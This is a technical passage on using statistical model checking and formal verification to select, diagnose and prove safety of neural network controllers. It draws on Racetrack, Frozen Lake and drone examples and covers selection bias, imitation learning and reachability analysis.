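Sometimes the engineer does not know in advance how many networks the search will need. D'Argenio and colleagues handle this by giving each new batch a fixed fraction of the error probability that remains. With a fraction of one half and κ = 0.05, the first batch gets 0.025, the next 0.0125, and so on. The engineer can stop after any batch, because the total never exceeds 0.05. For batches of ten networks and an error bound of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 33,000 runs per network in the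 first batch and 47,000 in the fifth.

### Six architectures with ten seeds each

Suppose the engineer uses ten random seeds to train each of the six Racetrack designs with one to three hidden layers and widths from 32 to 256. A controller must reach the goal within 100 steps without crashing, with probability at least 0.90. The results in this example are invented.

The simplest plan would be to check all 60 networks equally. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs to estimate one network's success probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. If all 60 intervals have to hold simultaneously at that confidence, each interval's allowed error probability κ falls from 0.05 to 0.05/60, and the number rises to 38,917 runs per network. It only about doubles because it depends on the logarithm of κ.

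This is the Bonferroni correction, which works even if the estimates depend on one another. If the networks' runs are independent, each interval needs a confidence of only 0.95^(1/60) under the Šidák correction, and the required number of runs falls to 38,791. The reduction is so small that D'Argenio and colleagues use Bonferroni throughout. Estimates of several requirements from the same runs are not independent, so they need Bonferroni.

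In total, the simple plan takes about 2.3 million runs. With successive elimination in four rounds there are 240 possible intervals, each with κ = 0.05/240. Suppose the leader's estimate stays at 0.974:

| Total runs per surviving network | Interval half-width | Drops out if the estimate is below | Networks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.096 | 0.782 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 0.048 | 0.878 | 45 |
| 8,000 | 0.024 | 0.926 | 25 |
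| 32,000 | 0.012 | 0.950 | 12 |

This takes 976,500 runs, about half of the 1.92 million needed to run every network 32,000 times. At 0.08 seconds per run, the 976,500 runs would take roughly 22 hours on one processor. With the narrower Clopper-Pearson intervals, many networks would drop out sooner.

An engineer who needs one controller can now choose among the 12 survivors. Choosing an architecture needs a different stopping rule. A network with a success probability of 0.94 loses to the leader but still meets the requirement, so its architecture should get credit for it. For this purpose the engineer keeps simulating each network until its interval lies entirely above or entirely below 0.90. Both rules can use the same intervals, since all 240 hold simultaneously. Suppose every network gets a clear verdict:

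| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Networks that pass | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 64 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 2 × 32 | 64 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 2 × 64 | 128 | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 3 × 64 | 192 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 2 × 128 | 256 | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The interval for each architecture's pass rate is wide, even though it is nearly certain whether each trained network passes. With ten seeds per architecture, Fisher's exact test can detect only large differences in pass rate. The test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if two architectures had the same pass rate. For ten passes against two, this probability is 0.0007, small enough to rule out the single-layer design even after a correction for all 15 possible pairs. For ten against six, it is 0.087, which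 is weak evidence even without a correction.

The comparison therefore eliminates the single-layer design and leaves the other five. The engineer can train more seeds of those five and repeat the comparison, but detecting small differences takes many seeds. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% pass rate from a 70% one, the engineer needs about 60 seeds of each architecture. It may then be wiser to accept that several designs are good enough and choose the smallest.

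### Why the winner needs fresh runs

Suppose all 60 networks fail in exactly 1% of runs, and the engineer simulates 1,000 runs of each. On average, a network will fail 10 times. The one with the fewest failures will typically fail 3 or 4 times, and there is an 83% chance that it fails 4 times or fewer. It looks more than twice as safe as it is, only because the engineer picked the luckiest of 60 results.

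An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this. For 3 failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.06% to 0.87%, which excludes the true 1%. D'Argenio and colleagues compare the problem to repeating a series of coin tosses a million times and keeping only the series with the most heads. An interval computed from that series will almost certainly exclude 50%, even if the coin is fair.

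Pass/fail checks have the same weakness. If 60 networks each fail in 1% of runs, about three of them will still pass the earlier test, which requires 299 runs without a failure. An engineer who keeps training new networks until one passes will eventually get a pass, even if the failure rate has not improved.

One remedy is to correct for all 60 candidates. With κ = 0.05/60, the upper limit for 3 failures rises to about 1.4%, so the interval includes the true value. The other remedy is to choose the winner, simulate it again, and estimate its failure rate from the new runs alone. An ordinary interval is then valid because the new runs didn't influence the choice. In the example of 60 identical networks, the winner would show about 10 failures in the next 1,000 runs. D'Argenio and colleagues re-test this way, and set aside as many runs for the final evaluation as for the whole selection. For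 a single winner, 9,701 new runs are enough for a sound error bound of 0.01.

The re-test has to be a single attempt. If the winner fails and the engineer re-tests the runner-up, and then the next network, the re-test becomes another round of selection and needs its own correction.

Testing the winning network on fresh runs does not remove selection bias from a claim about its architecture. If all six architectures had a true pass rate of 80%, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them had ten passes from ten trained networks. For an architecture chosen in advance, ten passes out of ten would support a pass rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence, but correcting for the choice among six lowers that figure to 62%. To claim more, the engineer has to train networks of the chosen architecture from new seeds and count only those.

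### When safety, speed and size conflict

The safest network may be slow to reach the goal, or too large for the processor or the final proof. Engineers can set a minimum for safety and a maximum for size, drop every network that violates either, and pick the one that reaches the goal fastest from the rest. D'Argenio and colleagues describe a tool, UPPAAL Stratego, that works similarly. It first enforces the hard constraints, then optimises another quantity among the remaining strategies, and evaluates the result by SMC.

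This order also prevents small statistical differences from deciding the outcome. Suppose the best 3 × 64 network in the example succeeds in 97.4% of runs and the best 2 × 32 network in 96.8%. Their intervals overlap, and both clearly exceed the required 90%. The smaller network has 64 hidden neurons instead of 192, a major advantage if an exhaustive check comes next. The 2 × 32 architecture has a lower estimated pass rate, but if its true rate is 60%, an engineer who trains and checks three networks has about a 94% chance that at least one passes.

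A weighted sum of the goals looks more flexible but can hide good options. Consider three networks:

- One crashes in 1% of runs and takes 40 steps on average.
- One crashes in 3% and takes 36 steps.
- One crashes in 4% and takes 20 steps.

The 36-step network is the right choice for an engineer who wants the fastest network with a crash rate of at most 3%. But under any weighting of crashes and steps, either the 40-step or the 20-step network scores better.

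If nobody can say in advance how much speed to give up for safety, the engineer can show the whole trade-off as a Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. All three networks above are on it. D'Argenio and colleagues estimate such fronts by SMC, measuring all the goals on the same runs. Their most cautious rule drops a candidate only if another is better on every goal and the two candidates' intervals don't overlap on any of them. Network size needs no interval because the engineer knows it exactly.

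Their fronts also include mixtures of strategies, which makes sense in theory but less so for a vehicle. A vehicle could choose a network at random before each trip, using the 1% network a third of the time and the 4% network otherwise. It would crash in 3% of trips and take about 27 steps on average, fewer than the 36-step network. But it would have to carry both networks, and someone would have to verify both. Passengers would also face a 4% risk of crashing on two trips out of three.

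### Published comparisons

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* comes closest to comparing architectures by simulation. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues trained six networks to steer a small racing car round a right-hand corner in a hallway. Each network takes 21 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) as input and has two tanh layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. They trained two networks of width 64 and one of width 128 with each of two related actor-critic methods, DDPG and TD3.

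They simulated 50,000 runs of every network with each of three scanner models. In each run they recorded how close the car came to violating its minimum distance from the wall. They then computed a 95% confidence upper bound on the value at risk, which here is the shortfall that at most 10% of runs exceed. A negative bound means that the car stays farther from the wall than the minimum in at least 90% of runs.

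| Training method and hidden layers | Scanner model used in training | Five random rays missing | Scanner model learned from real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.122 |
| DDPG, 2 × 64, another seed | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 | −0.037 | 0.165 | 0.119 |
| TD3, 2 × 64 | −0.059 | 0.084 | 0.085 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, another seed | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| TD3, 2 × 128 | −0.067 | 0.041 | 0.080 |

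The results do not show which width is better. With the training scanner model, the wider network was the worst of the three DDPG networks but the best of the three TD3 networks. With the model learned from real data, each wider network fell between the two narrow ones trained by the same method. The seed can also matter a lot. The networks in the first two rows of the table share a design and training method and are almost identical on the training model, but their risks with missing rays are 0.111 and 0.026. Simulation error is unlikely to explain this gap, since each network was simulated 50,000 times.

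The evidence about the training method is slightly better. With the learned scanner model, all three TD3 networks had lower risk than all three DDPG networks. But even if the method made no difference, one method's networks would all have lower risk than the other's by chance one time in ten.

The comparison is more informative for choosing a network to deploy. The two networks with the lowest risk on the training model had the highest and third-highest risk on the learned one. Cleaveland and colleagues also varied how much of the worst tail they counted. One of the narrow DDPG networks did well with missing rays, but other networks did better in the most extreme runs. An engineer who compared only typical runs might have chosen this network, which did much worse than those others on the learned model.

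Cleaveland and colleagues' other case study, an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, compares four networks with the same architecture, two layers of 32 units. The networks differ in the safe distance range used in the reward. The study is still a useful example of screening, because each network ran 5,000 times in a fast, simplified model and 300 times in a slow, detailed simulator. The same two networks had the lowest risk in both, but in the opposite order.

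SMC has been used for longer to tune conventional controllers. David, Du and colleagues used it in *Optimizing control strategy using statistical model checking* (2013) to choose several cost parameters that affect a building's energy consumption. They wanted to avoid estimating consumption separately for every parameter value. They ran the experiment with the model checker UPPAAL, whose replication page lists the stages: generate data by simulation, balance the data, run an analysis of variance, compute means, and compute the Pareto front.

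Analysis of variance splits the total variation in the results into a part for each parameter and a remainder due to chance. It could do the same for a network's width and depth, but the runs would have to be counted differently. In a conventional controller, the parameter values fully determine the behaviour, so every simulation run is new evidence about them. A network's behaviour also depends on the seed. If the engineer treated 1,000 simulation runs of one network as 1,000 independent observations of its architecture, the analysis would find significant differences almost everywhere, most of them due to the seeds. The comparison has to use one result per trained network, or a nested analysis that separates the variation between seeds from the variation between runs.

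No published controlled study seems to use SMC to select the architecture of a neural controller. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) selects among three architectures, but during training and without SMC. One candidate has about as many parameters as the best-performing design but only one convolutional layer, and another has as many layers but fewer parameters. This is a sensible way to separate the effects of depth and size, and an SMC study could do the same.

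Even the Racetrack network did not come from such a comparison. Gros and colleagues say only that they wanted a simple network that could still learn useful controllers. They give no results for the designs they tried and rejected, so readers can't tell whether a network with two layers of 32 neurons would have crashed more often.

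## Finding where a controller fails and whether its architecture is the cause

In the invented comparison of six designs, four of the ten 2 × 32 networks failed the requirement. The pass rate does not show whether the design is too small to drive the track well or whether training went wrong with those four seeds. An engineer who wants to keep this small design can investigate by finding where on the track the networks fail and then changing one possible cause at a time.

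### One estimate for each starting state

Gros and colleagues made their Racetrack maps by running the SMC check from every free cell, with the vehicle starting at rest, and colouring each cell by the result.

Such a map shows failures that can be missed in an average. Suppose 3% of the cells lie in one bend, and the probability of reaching the goal from there falls from 0.95 to 0.20 during training. This lowers the average over all cells by only 0.0225, so the average still rises if the probability increases by 0.03 everywhere else.

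Each cell has a 5% chance of an error above 0.01. One of the three maps has 30 × 33 cells, so up to about 50 of its estimates may be off by more than 0.01. A single cell with an odd colour is weak evidence of a real failure, but random error is very unlikely to produce a connected patch of bad cells. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 53,000 runs per cell, instead of 18,445, for 95% confidence that all 990 estimates are within 0.01 of the true values.

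A map of this kind leaves out speed. A vehicle may get round a bend easily if it starts at rest beside it, but fail if it arrives at three cells per step. The engineer can draw more maps for a few starting velocities. Marking where the failed runs ended also helps. If most ended in the same bend, the cells before that bend look bad for the same reason, and only the bend needs attention.

Many tasks have no road that can be coloured to show where the controller fails. For a drone, the engineer might divide the states into regions by height and speed, draw random starting states within each region and compute one success probability per region. Large regions can hide failures, because if one state in fifty always leads to failure, the region's success probability drops by only two percentage points. Gros and colleagues leave open how to choose the regions in general.

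### What the Racetrack maps revealed

The crash probability generally rose with the distance to the goal, as one would expect, since a longer drive passes more walls. Distance may therefore be enough to explain a high crash probability in cells far from the goal, but not in cells close to it. On the smallest map, which was otherwise fairly safe, the left turn just before the goal was relatively dangerous.

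On the 30 × 33 map, 20,000 further training episodes raised the return but created a weak area near the start. The earlier network had the same architecture and did better in that area, so the architecture can represent a controller that copes with it. However, the later network was better overall, so the architecture may still be unable to represent a controller that does equally well in that area and on the rest of the track. Gros and colleagues suggest starting more training episodes in the weak area.

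The cause is clearer on the ring-shaped map. Training only from the starting line probably caused the gap in the top half of the ring, since the same architecture trained from random points did not have it. But the highest-return network on this map also trained from random points and still drove dangerously from significant parts of the track, so the choice of starting points was not the only problem.

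The controller that fell short of the optimum at a 50% chance of a slip was trained at 20%. Gros and colleagues describe two ways an engineer can respond to such a result: relax the test, since even the best controller sometimes fails on a road that slippery, or reject the network and retrain it. The result is not evidence against the architecture, because the network was not trained for those conditions. Only a network of the same design trained at 50% could provide that evidence.

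All these findings concern individual trained networks. They show that such failures occur, but not how often.

### What a map costs

Gros and colleagues found that calling the network added little to simulation time, and that building the network, which happens once at the start, took at most 6 milliseconds. Their simple hand-written controller needed more runs than the network, because it drove more riskily and its results varied more.

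The easy-hard-easy pattern over training, in which partly trained networks take longest to check, also appears within a single map. Gros and colleagues compared a good network with a bad one on a finer version of the track. Near the starting line, the bad network was quicker to check because it almost never reached the goal. In the first bend, where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes crashed, it took longer to check than the good network, sometimes ten times as long or more. Return is a poor predictor of checking time, since networks with half the maximum return took about as long to check as well-trained ones, though their times varied more.

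Large maps take a long time to check, mostly because they have many cells. Dividing every cell into 25 smaller ones turns 990 cells into 24,750, and each run also takes longer. The scaling study took 158,377 processing hours, about 18 years on a single processor. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. An engineer looking for weak areas can also accept a larger error. With ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires only 738 runs per cell, which is enough to tell a success probability of 0.25 from one of 0.9.

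### Separating the architecture from other causes

Let p be the network's success probability from some region, and p* the best value any controller can achieve there, which a probabilistic model checker can compute if the model is small enough. The failure probability then has two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p*) + (p* − p)

The first part is unavoidable in this model. The second comes from the network's decisions. To find out how much of it the architecture could explain, let q be the highest success probability that any network of the same architecture has reached from that region. Then

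p* − p = (p* − q) + (q − p)

The architecture can account for at most p* − q, because a network with the same design has already reached q. This bound shrinks whenever the engineer finds a better network with that design.

Suppose a network succeeds in 62% of runs from a sharp bend, where the best achievable value is 97%. The engineer tries the cheapest changes first (the numbers are invented):

1. Check the networks from the other seeds. The best of them succeeds in 70% of runs from the bend.
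2. Start more training episodes in the bend. This raises the figure to 84%.
3. Train for twice as long. It rises to 86%.
4. Train the same architecture to imitate an optimal controller. It reaches 95%.

The architecture now accounts for at most 2 of the 35 percentage points that the first network lost through its decisions, or 3 points if the last estimate is 0.01 too high. The engineer should confirm the 95% on fresh runs, since it is the best of several results. The engineer should also check the rest of the map, because a network that drives the bend well but has become worse elsewhere on the track does not show that the architecture can handle the whole track.

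| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network matches the best achievable value | The failures are unavoidable in this model | Whether the model is realistic |
| It falls short of that value | Better decisions exist | Whether the architecture, the training or missing inputs are to blame |
| Another seed succeeds in the same region | The architecture can handle the region | How often training will find such a network |
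| Every seed fails in the same region | The networks share a cause | Whether it is the architecture, the reward, the starting states or the inputs |
| New starting states or longer training remove the failure | The earlier training was inadequate | Whether a different design would have learned sooner |
| A network of this design imitates a good controller successfully | The architecture can represent a good controller | Whether reinforcement learning can find it |
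| Imitation fails | Very little on its own | Whether the data, the expert or the architecture is to blame |

These tests can rule out the architecture as the cause of a failure, but they can hardly ever prove that it is the cause, because some untried set of weights might still work. If every easy change fails and a larger network succeeds under the same training, the architecture becomes the most likely cause. The larger network may still just be easier to train, which the engineer can check by training the small network to imitate it. If the small network then performs as well, it had enough capacity and the difficulty was in learning the weights.

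Training settings such as the learning rate are worth checking before the network's size. In a thesis that used PyDSMC for part of its analysis, Sauer found that these settings can greatly affect the balance between safety and task performance.

### Training a network to imitate a good controller

An imitation test needs an expert, meaning a controller that already performs well. The network learns to predict the action the expert would take in each of many states, and SMC then measures how well the resulting controller performs. For small models, probabilistic model checkers can supply an optimal expert. An expert that maximises only the probability of reaching the goal may take more steps than necessary, so it makes sense to choose, among the controllers with the highest probability, one that takes the fewest steps on average.

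A comparison on Racetrack shows why a failed imitation is weak evidence that the architecture is at fault. *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Gros, Höller and colleagues, 2020) used the usual Racetrack architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, for every network. The chance of a slip was 10% instead of 20%. The expert was A*, a search algorithm that finds a shortest path to the goal.

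They trained networks in three ways:

- In passive imitation, the network learned from about 100,000 states labelled by the expert.
- In DAgger, an imitating network drove by itself, the expert labelled the states it reached, and training continued on the enlarged data. This added another 100,000 labelled states in 20 rounds.
- In deep Q-learning, the network learned from rewards over 100,000 episodes, without an expert.

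They then ran every controller 10,000 times in each setting, from the same starting states and for at most 1,000 steps. Without slips, every controller always reached the goal from the starting line. With slips, the deep Q-learning network reached it more than 1.5 times as often as the DAgger network. Deep Q-learning also had the highest success rate in every harder setting, and DAgger did better than passive imitation.

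The imitation-trained network probably failed because of the expert it copied, though an engineer who had tried only imitation might have concluded that two layers of 64 neurons were too few. The expert's shortest path runs close to the walls, which is safe only for a driver that makes no mistakes, and a learned copy always makes some. The deep Q-learning network took more steps than any other when it succeeded, but it kept farther from danger.

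The networks' individual decisions were a misleading guide to how often they crashed. Passive imitation networks chose the optimal action most often, and deep Q-learning networks chose more actions that made a crash unavoidable, yet the deep Q-learning networks crashed less. Gros, Höller and colleagues infer that these networks avoid the states in which they would make fatal choices. A test that samples states from all over the track still counts those choices.

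The comparison has two weaknesses. Deep Q-learning saw more data, since each of its 100,000 episodes contained many steps. The comparison also used each method's best controller, chosen from 120 saved networks for each kind of imitation but only eight for deep Q-learning. This selection favoured imitation, but deep Q-learning still performed better.

The study also tested linear controllers, which have no hidden layer. They had the lowest success rates, especially when starting from random positions and velocities. The architecture is a more plausible cause here because one of the two fitting methods was logistic regression. That method has no poor local optima, so bad luck in training is an unlikely explanation.

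A controller can agree with the expert almost perfectly and still be useless. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a game in which a robot crosses a slippery grid to a target while avoiding holes. In its hypothetical example, a network agrees with the expert in every state except one, where it steers the robot into a hole. A 10 × 10 grid with walls round the border has 64 inner cells, so one wrong action still leaves at least 98% agreement if most of those cells are free. If every route to the target passes through the bad cell, the robot falls into the hole at least 83% of the times it gets there, because the intended move succeeds at least that often.

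Statistical model checking was used to evaluate a network trained on 760,000 examples to imitate an optimal expert. On 1,000 random layouts, with 100 games on each, the expert won 93% of games and the network won 81%. The 12-point gap alone is not enough to tell whether the network was too small or the examples were badly chosen.

Their Pac-Man experiment shows how much the choice of training examples can affect performance. The expert was a model checker that computed, for each move, the probability of avoiding the ghosts over the next few steps. In each round, the network played 4,000 games, and the program added to the training data every position where one of the network's estimates was off by more than 0.2. After five rounds, the network kept Pac-Man safe for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the expert. A network trained on the same number of random positions, 226,000,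 did so in only 18%. Creating the data and training took 9,000 processor hours, so ruling out the architecture as the cause of a failure this way requires a lot of computation.

Even a successful imitation does not prove that deep Q-learning could train the same architecture. An imitating network only has to rank the right action first, while a network trained by deep Q-learning also has to estimate the return of every action.

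### Using the results in further training

Once the engineer knows where a network is weak, training can concentrate there. Meerkamp (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Refinement*, automated this for Racetrack. His program first trains a network until the return stops rising. It then alternates between an SMC check of every cell and 1,000 more training episodes. If g(c) is the estimated probability of reaching the goal from cell c, one version of the method starts the next episodes in c with probability

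(1 − g(c)) / Σ(1 − g(c′))

where the sum runs over all possible starting cells c′. A cell with a success probability of 0.20 therefore gets 16 times as many starts as one with 0.95. Another version uses the results to decide which stored experiences the network should learn from more often.

Meerkamp reports that these methods improved the controllers on tasks whose regions differ in difficulty, and made them more stable on all the tasks he considered. The checks require far more simulation than the training. With 738 runs per cell and up to 990 cells, one check can take about 730,000 runs, while the training that follows takes only 1,000 episodes.

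*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2021, extended in 2023) developed this idea further. According to the project page of *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, an evaluation stage interrupts training at regular intervals, finds the regions where the controller performs poorly and changes the training priorities. The aim is to direct training to rare but critical situations and to let the engineer train for the actual requirement even if the reward is only a rough substitute for it. The project page reports significant improvements in both respects.

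Starting more episodes wherever the success probability is low can direct training to cells where the network cannot improve. Suppose the network succeeds with probability 0.30 from one cell, which is the best achievable there, and 0.60 from another, where the best is 0.95. Meerkamp's formula gives the first cell more starts, although no further training can help there. The regret, which is the best achievable probability minus the network's own, is 0 for the first cell and 0.35 for the second.

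*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2024) combines evaluation stages with regret and with restoring saved states. Restoring a state lets a training episode begin in a difficult situation, such as moving at speed close to a wall, instead of at rest. Scherer noted in a 2025 thesis that the method had so far been shown to work only in discrete settings, so evidence from Racetrack may not carry over to a robot with continuous movements.

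Evaluation stages also affect the choice of architecture. If only the small candidate gets extra training in its weak areas, the comparison no longer measures the effect of size. Every candidate should get the same number of stages, and the engineer should count the simulation time as part of the training budget.

### Checking the decisions that matter most

A map can waste many runs on states where the controller's choice hardly matters. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use the formal model to decide which of the network's decisions to look at. Their algorithm works as follows:

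1. For every state, compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe over all possible controllers.
2. Rank each state by how much a single decision there can change the best probability still achievable afterwards.
3. Ask the network for its action in the highest-ranked states, and remove the other actions from the model there.
4. Recompute the two probabilities, and repeat until they nearly agree in every state or the testing budget runs out.

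The true probability always lies between the two values. If the lower value meets the safety threshold, the network is proved safe from that state, even if the algorithm has never evaluated many of the network's later decisions.

The small track in the earlier illustration shows how the ranking works when the requirement is safe arrival instead of safety. At cell (5, 1) with velocity (2, 0), every action leads to a crash, so the rank is 0 and the network's decision doesn't need checking. At the start, braking leaves a 0.9536 chance of success and turning upwards at once leaves 0.16. The rank is the difference, about 0.79, so the network's decision there is well worth checking.

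Pranger and colleagues tested two networks on a grid with 196 states, where an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. The first network had trained from a single starting state. After 33 queries, the algorithm had proved it safe in 145 states and unsafe in the other 51, whereas querying in random order meant querying almost all 196 states. The second network had trained from random starting states and was safe in every state where safety was possible. As on the ring-shaped Racetrack map, the choice of starting states probably explains the difference in safety.

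They also checked drone controllers computed by a different method, on a model with 25,517 states. In moderate wind, the controllers were safe wherever safety was possible. At the two strongest wind settings, the algorithm found 15 and 775 states in which the controller was unsafe although a safe choice existed. At one wind setting, the ranking cut the total time from 1,793 seconds to 270.

The Atari game Skiing has about 2.2 million states, and testing every important one took too long. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested 20% of each group. If any tested state failed, they counted the whole group as unsafe, and otherwise as safe. With an average of 25 states per group, this reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the running time from 127 minutes to 86.

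With grouping, however, the method no longer gives a proof. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe, testing five at random misses it 80% of the time, and if two are unsafe, it misses both 63% of the time. The method also needs a complete formal model, so it can't be used for a task that exists only as a simulator.

### When the test becomes part of the training

A requirement is less informative as a test if it was also used to guide training. One reason is selection bias, which affects any search. Meerkamp, for example, kept the network with the highest average success probability in the checks that also guided training, which biases that estimate upward. Fresh runs of the chosen network correct this bias.

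The engineer chose starts at rest because they were easy to list, and hoped that a network that passed from all of them would also drive safely at speed. That hope is reasonable if training never used those results. But after many rounds of training on those starts, the network may have improved only there. Fresh runs from the same starts still give correct estimates, but the estimates are weaker evidence about the situations the engineer left out.

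The remedy is to keep some tests out of the training loop. For Racetrack, these could be starts at various speeds, a different slip probability or an unfamiliar map. Reserving single cells from the same map would be a weak test, because a network trained in the neighbouring cells will probably do well in them too. Reserving a whole bend would be stricter, but the vehicle may have to drive that bend, and leaving it out of training could itself cause the network to fail there. Varying the speed or the slip probability makes this problem easier to avoid. Once the engineer uses a reserved test to adjust the training, that test is part of the training loop, and the next network needs a new one.

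## Checking the last candidates exhaustively

A search usually ends with a few networks that have passed every simulated test. Those tests can miss rare failures and reveal little about starting states that the engineer never sampled. A proof covers every case in a stated region, including the rare ones.

A proof also avoids the selection problem that makes the luckiest of 60 networks look safer than it is. The proof holds no matter how many other networks the engineer tried first, so the engineer doesn't need to run a fresh test of the proved statement on the chosen network.

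In return, the engineer needs a precise model of everything the statement covers and a lot of computing time, and may still get no verdict. Checking gets harder as the statement covers more, from one decision to a fixed number of steps to unlimited time.

### One decision

A neural network verifier searches for an input that meets a condition P and produces an output that meets a condition Q, where Q usually describes behaviour the engineer wants to rule out. If it finds one, it reports SAT (satisfiable) and returns the input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, it reports UNSAT, and the requirement holds for every input that meets P.

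A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a vehicle's sideways offset x from the middle of its lane lies between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The network outputs the motor power p = h₁ + h₂ and the steering u = h₂ − h₁. The engineer wants to prove that p never exceeds 1.5.

Interval propagation works forward through the layers:

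1. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1].
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1].
3. The sum p therefore lies in [0, 2].

The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the requirement, even though p equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The error arises in the third step, which ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x. The neuron h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, and h₂ reaches 1 only at x = −1, so they can't both be 1 at once. Such an over-approximation can cause a false alarm, but it can't prove a requirement that the network violates.

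One remedy is to split the region at x = 0. For x ≥ 0, h₂ is 0 and p lies in [0, 1]. The same bound on p holds for x ≤ 0. An exact constraint solver splits in a similar way, treating each ReLU as either on or off.

The other remedy is to bound each neuron with a formula in x instead of a number. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, and adding these bounds gives p ≤ 1 without splitting. Linear bounds are not always this tight in larger networks, so many verifiers combine them with splitting.

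### A fixed number of steps

Reachability analysis tracks the controller and the vehicle together. It starts from a box of initial states, bounds the network's outputs over that box, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this step from each new set. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the vehicle is safe for all the computed steps from every initial state in the box.

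The over-approximation can grow at every step. Suppose the vehicle in the example moves by half its steering output, so that x′ = x + 0.5u. Since u equals −x, the offset halves each time. With plain intervals, u can be anywhere in [−1, 1] regardless of x, including values that steer the vehicle further from the middle, so the computed range for x′ is [−1.5, 1.5].

Linear bounds do better because they keep the connection between x and u. ReLU(z) is at least z/2, which gives u ≤ (1 − x)/2 − x/2 = 0.5 − x. The next offset is then at most 0.5x + 0.25, which never exceeds 0.75. The lower bound follows by symmetry.

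| Steps | True largest offset | Bound from plain intervals | Bound from linear formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.06 |

A constraint solver can also check several decisions in a row by linking copies of the network, one for each decision. The number of ReLUs grows with the number of decisions. For the Racetrack network with two layers of 64 ReLUs, ten linked copies contain 1,280 ReLUs.

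### Unlimited time

A proof for ten steps does not show that the vehicle is safe at the eleventh. Safety at every step can be proved with an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the vehicle cannot leave in a single step. The linear bounds above show that the interval [−1, 1] is an invariant. From any offset in this interval, the next offset lies in [−0.75, 0.75], so the vehicle never leaves it.

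Finding such a set is usually the hard part. According to Gross and Spieker, a 2021 method by Bacci and colleagues was the first to check whether a neural controller keeps a system in a safe region for unlimited time. The method encloses the reachable states in polyhedra and encodes each ReLU network as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables.

Another approach, k-induction, proves that a requirement always holds by showing that the system cannot violate it within k steps of a valid start, and that k good steps in a row, from any state, cannot lead to a bad one. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied this to Aurora, a controller that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over a network. They raised k one step at a time, and k never had to exceed 2 for the four requirements they report.

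One requirement failed because Aurora did not always lower its sending rate at the next step when network conditions were poor. A binary search then found how poor conditions must be before it always does, which replaces the failed requirement with a weaker one that holds.

A barrier certificate is a function B that describes the boundary of a safe set. For a system without randomness, B must be at most 0 at every start state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step may lead from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. In the lane example, B(x) = x² − 1 works.

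With randomness, the engineer looks for a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s₀ is then at most V(s₀). Suppose each step halves the offset with probability 0.8, but a gust doubles it with probability 0.2, and the lane ends at an offset of 1. Then V(x) = x² works, because

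0.8 · (x/2)² + 0.2 · (2x)² = x²

From an offset of 0.1, the probability that the vehicle ever leaves the lane is at most 1%. The exact value is about 0.4%, so this bound is also an over-approximation.

### How the architecture affects the effort

If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign over the whole region, the ReLU is linear there and needs no splitting. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases. If simple bounds decide 108 of the Racetrack network's 128 hidden neurons, the other 20 leave about a million combinations. A smaller input region can help as much as a smaller network because the bounds can decide more of the neurons.

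A wider network has more neurons that may be undecided. The bounds loosen from layer to layer in a deeper network, so more of the later neurons tend to stay undecided. The verifier approximates tanh neurons poorly over a wide interval.

The input dimension matters most when the verifier splits the input region. Cutting each input's range into four parts gives 256 boxes for four inputs and almost 17 million for twelve. Racetrack's 15 inputs would give over a billion, but a closed-loop check can split only the position and velocity because they determine the other 11 inputs.

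*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) reports single-core running times for the reachability tool Polar on networks of several sizes, trained for small control problems.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 17 s | 3 s |
| B1 | 2 | 3 × 100 | 125 s | did not finish |
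| B2 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 5 s | 3 s |
| B2 | 2 | 3 × 100 | did not finish | did not finish |
| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 18 s | 8 s |
| B3 | 2 | 3 × 100 | 91 s | 14 s |
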